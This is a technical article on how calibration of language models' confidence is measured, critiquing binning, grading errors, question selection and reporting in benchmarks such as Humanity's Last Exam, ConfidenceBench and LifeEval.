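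**Stated confidence.** Asking for a percentage works with any model, including those whose developers don't release token probabilities, and most current benchmarks do it.

The three kinds of score can give very different results for one model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 short factual questions. Its L2 error with 20 equal-width bins was 0.251 for agreement among 16 samples, 0.700 for the probability of "True" and 0.778 for stated confidence. If the questions are independent, the standard error of each figure is at most about 0.013, too small for noise to explain these differences.

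The ranking of token probabilities and stated confidence can also reverse between datasets. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) compared the two for GPT-4o's answers after step-by-step reasoning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the ECE was 0.027 for token probabilities and 0.310 for stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, it was 0.488 for token probabilities and 0.159 for stated confidence. They report no confidence intervals, but differences this large would exceed sampling noise with even a few hundred questions.

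### Stated percentages cluster on a few values

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per question from three small open models. Most of the stated confidences were one of a few high values, even when the answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. GPT-5.2's stated confidences, described earlier, also clustered on a few values.

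As with any model that gives few different scores, clustering makes calibration easier to measure. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

Without bins, the L1 error is 0.10, and each gap is at least four standard errors from zero. With ten equal-width bins, the ECE depends on which bin gets a score that falls exactly on an edge. If bins include their lower edge, 0.80 and 0.85 share a bin, their gaps cancel, and the ECE is 0.04. If bins include their upper edge, 0.85 and 0.90 share a bin, and the ECE is 0.10.

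Papers rarely say whether a value on the edge between two bins goes in the upper or lower bin. Michael and colleagues give a formula in which bins include the upper edge, but their text and calibration plots use bins that include the lower edge. The difference could matter because four of their models gave only rounded values on one of the tests, and rounded values can fall exactly on an edge.

### Humanity's Last Exam

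The most widely reported calibration figure for frontier models comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The reported figure is the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

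√(Σ_b (n_b / n) · (ȳ_b − s̄_b)²),

which is the L2 version of the binned error, written as a percentage.

Descriptions of its bins conflict. The paper only cites the code of an earlier publication. Matta and colleagues describe 20 equal-width bins. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) say they followed the official code with p = 2 and β = 100, and they call β a smoothing parameter.

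*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the mean confidence and RMS error of four OpenAI models, both as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference | Reported RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85 | 83 |
| o3-mini | 13.4 | 96 | 83 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 59 | 57 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 35 | 34 |

The RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, however the answers are binned. Yet every reported value is smaller, and rounding could explain only o3's. If both columns cover the same answers, the calculation must have left some out.

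The results for all four models are consistent with code that sorts the answers by confidence, puts 100 in each bin, adds any remainder to the last bin, and then skips that bin. For o1, this would remove about 4% of the answers and give roughly √0.96 × 0.85 = 0.83, as reported. Skipping the last of 20 equal-width bins would probably remove most of o1's answers and lower the figure far more. So β is most likely the number of answers per bin, and the published errors are probably a few points too low for very confident models.

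With 100 answers per bin and 50% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured RMS calibration error of about 5% from sampling noise alone. This noise hardly affects current results because it adds to the squared error, so a true error of 40% would be measured as about 40.3%. The noise will matter once models' calibration errors fall below about 10%.

The random variation in each figure matters more. For errors well above the floor, the standard error is at most about 0.5/√n, or one percentage point for 2,500 independent questions. A difference of less than about three points between two models' errors may therefore be due to chance.

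By that standard, many published differences are real. In the paper, GPT-5 has a calibration error of 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 72%. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, errors range from 20% to 89%. The second- and third-place models have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20% and 51%. The errors of the first- and sixth-place models, 39% and 38%, are too close to tell apart. The leaderboard gives 95% intervals for accuracy but not for calibration error, and it lists no calibration error for the fourth-place model, Sonnet 5.5.

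A model can have a low calibration error on HLE even if its confidences don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, o3's error went from 34% to 36%, a difference they don't consider significant. For o1, the error fell from 83% to 45%. When most answers are wrong, stating lower confidence reduces the error.

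### ConfidenceBench and LifeEval

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The main measure is the Brier score of the chosen answer. Always guessing at random with 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse. Some of the reported scores are:

| Model | Brier score |
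|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The error bars are standard deviations over the three runs, which used the same 200 questions, so they don't include variation from the choice of questions. For a Brier score near 0.1, the standard error from that choice could be as large as 0.02. Flash-Lite is clearly worse than the leaders, but the differences among the first five rows are too small to be convincing without a question-by-question comparison.

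The paper concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, isn't the best calibrated. But the two best Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, and a Brier score also measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper also defines an ECE with ten equal-width bins. With 200 questions and evenly spread confidence scores, a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07.

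One of the four categories contains 50 "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that strong models state 25% confidence on these questions but are right far more often than that. With 50 questions, guessing would usually give an accuracy between about 13% and 37%, so an accuracy of 35% would not be evidence of underconfidence.

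LifeEval, designed by Michael and colleagues, avoids label noise by comparing a model's stated probabilities with true probabilities from US life tables. In each of its 808 versions of one question, the model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. With ordinary right-or-wrong labels, noise alone would give a calibrated model an ECE of about 0.036 on 808 questions with 11 bins, if its scores were evenly spread.

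The ECE ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3. It averaged 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models. These figures have no confidence intervals, and rerunning the models could change small differences, such as the one between o3 (0.029) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.031). The gap between the reasoning and chat models is much larger, but it was measured on only one kind of question.

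### Missing confidences and related questions

Models sometimes refuse to answer or leave out the confidence, and benchmarks handle these cases differently. HLE's grading instructions record a missing confidence as 100%. ConfidenceBench replaces refusals and unreadable replies with a random answer at 25% confidence. Matta and colleagues exclude refusals and replies cut off for length.

The treatment of missing confidences can change the result substantially. Suppose a model has an RMS calibration error of 40% on the 95% of HLE questions where it states a confidence, and it gets the other 5% wrong. Counting those 5% as answered with 100% confidence raises the error to √(0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 1), or about 45%, while excluding them leaves it at 40%. Exclusion can make a model look better calibrated if its missing replies are mainly on hard questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, cleaning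 reduced a set of 230 logic questions to 86.

The standard errors above assume independent questions, but a benchmark may contain several questions about one passage or many versions of one template. A model that misunderstands the passage may answer every question about it wrongly with high confidence. Repeated runs on the same questions aren't independent either. If the results of two runs on the same question have a correlation of 0.8, three runs of 200 questions produce 600 answers but only about as much information as 231 independent ones. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole groups of related answers.

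### Errors in grading

An answer key or grader that makes mistakes changes the observed frequencies, and a larger test doesn't help. Let b be the probability that the grader accepts a right answer and a the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Among answers with true frequency η, the grader accepts a share of

a + (b − a)η.

With b = 0.90 and a = 0.02, a calibrated model that states 90% appears to be right only 81% of the time.

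Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that more data, averaging several annotators or taking a majority vote doesn't in general remove this bias. Their correction replaces each label A with

(A − a) / (b − a),

which has the right average at every score, and then computes the binned ECE as usual. In the example, it turns the observed 81% back into 90%. They also show how to estimate a and b without any true labels, from several annotators who make independent mistakes.

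These methods rely on two assumptions that language-model benchmarks may violate. The first is that error rates don't depend on the model's confidence score, but answer keys may be wrong more often on hard questions, where confidence could be lower. The second is that graders' errors are independent, but two automatic graders that use the same wrong key will make the same mistake. Having experts check a random sample of graded answers, without seeing the key, would be more reliable.

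HLE shows how large the effect can be. In an audit before its release, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers. Zhai and colleagues later checked all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some results on the text-only questions, all in percent, are:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | RMS error, original | RMS error, revised |
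|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 56 | 46 |

The calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for all seven models, well beyond sampling noise. Each model's fall was within 1.5 points of its rise in accuracy. The models' average confidence barely changed, so the original key made their overconfidence look worse than it was. The revision may overcorrect, since Zhai and colleagues used frontier models' answers to help find flawed questions. Even so, the remaining calibration errors of 32% or more are far too large to be noise.

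Grading may also explain the TruthfulQA results of Abbasli and colleagues. After temperature scaling, one small model has a Brier score of 0.007 on TruthfulQA, although its confidence scores barely rank right answers above wrong ones. That is possible only if nearly every answer got the same label, and the other reported figures imply that the label was "correct". The large calibration errors on TruthfulQA would then reflect underconfidence or a lenient grader, whereas Abbasli and colleagues attribute them to models confidently stating falsehoods.

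### The choice of questions

"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) includes short-answer questions only if every model in its initial check got them wrong. This selection makes the checked models look overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 60% confidence and gets 600 right. If the benchmark keeps only the other 400, the model's accuracy on it is zero and its calibration error is 60%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 were all used in the check, so their calibration errors of 83% to 89% are partly due to this selection. The effect should be weaker for later models, but it won't disappear if they tend to miss the same questions.

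Models' confidence also changes too little with the difficulty of the question. On the hardest LifeEval questions, which allow a margin of only one year, models stated an average confidence of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a reward that penalised the squared error of its confidence. The model's accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, but its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. A model like this can look calibrated on one benchmark and badly overconfident on a harder one.

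Even the wording of the prompt can affect a model's measured calibration. On GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, o3 was underconfident and had an RMS error of 24%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9%, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Is calibration the right criterion?

Matta and colleagues argued in July 2026 that calibration alone is not enough, because a constant score can be perfectly calibrated, a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark but not on parts of it, and a calibrated model's confidences may still break the rules of probability. When they sampled several answers to one question and asked for the model's confidence in each, the confidences for different answers added up to about 6 on average instead of 1.

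The first objection is correct but old, and it can be addressed by reporting a proper score or a measure of ranking alongside the calibration error. The second depends on how the parts are chosen. Matta and colleagues give the example of the questions a model got wrong, but even a model that reported the true probabilities would look overconfident on those. Parts chosen without looking at the answers, such as separate subjects, are a fair test, though each needs enough questions.

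The third objection is the most important, because calibration can't detect this kind of contradiction. However, one of the tests is too strict. It compares a model's confidence on a two-step question with its confidence on the second step after the tester supplies the answer to the first. Any drop counts as a violation, and 31% of questions show one when confidence is measured by agreement among samples. But suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to a composer having been born in France, and therefore 90% to the currency of his native country being the euro. If the tester then says he was born in Bhutan, the model's confidence in its answer about the currency may rationally be much lower. With 16 samples per question, chance will also produce some drops.

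A model's confidences can obey every rule of probability and still be far from the observed frequencies. Finding out how often answers given with "90%" confidence are right therefore requires measuring calibration, not just consistency.

### What a report should state

- The exact prompt and how the tester obtained the score, including the number of samples for agreement scores.
- How the benchmark's authors selected the questions, how many there are, which ones belong together, and how many times the model answered each.
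- The number of refusals and missing confidences, and how the calculation treats them.
- Who or what graded the answers, with an error rate from a hand-checked sample.
- The formula for the error, the number and type of bins, the rule for scores on an edge, and a link to the code.
- The average error that a perfectly calibrated model with the same scores would get, and an interval that allows for related questions.
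- Accuracy, mean confidence and a proper score.
- For stated percentages, a table of every value with its number of answers and the share that were right. Readers can compute any of the usual calibration errors from such a table.
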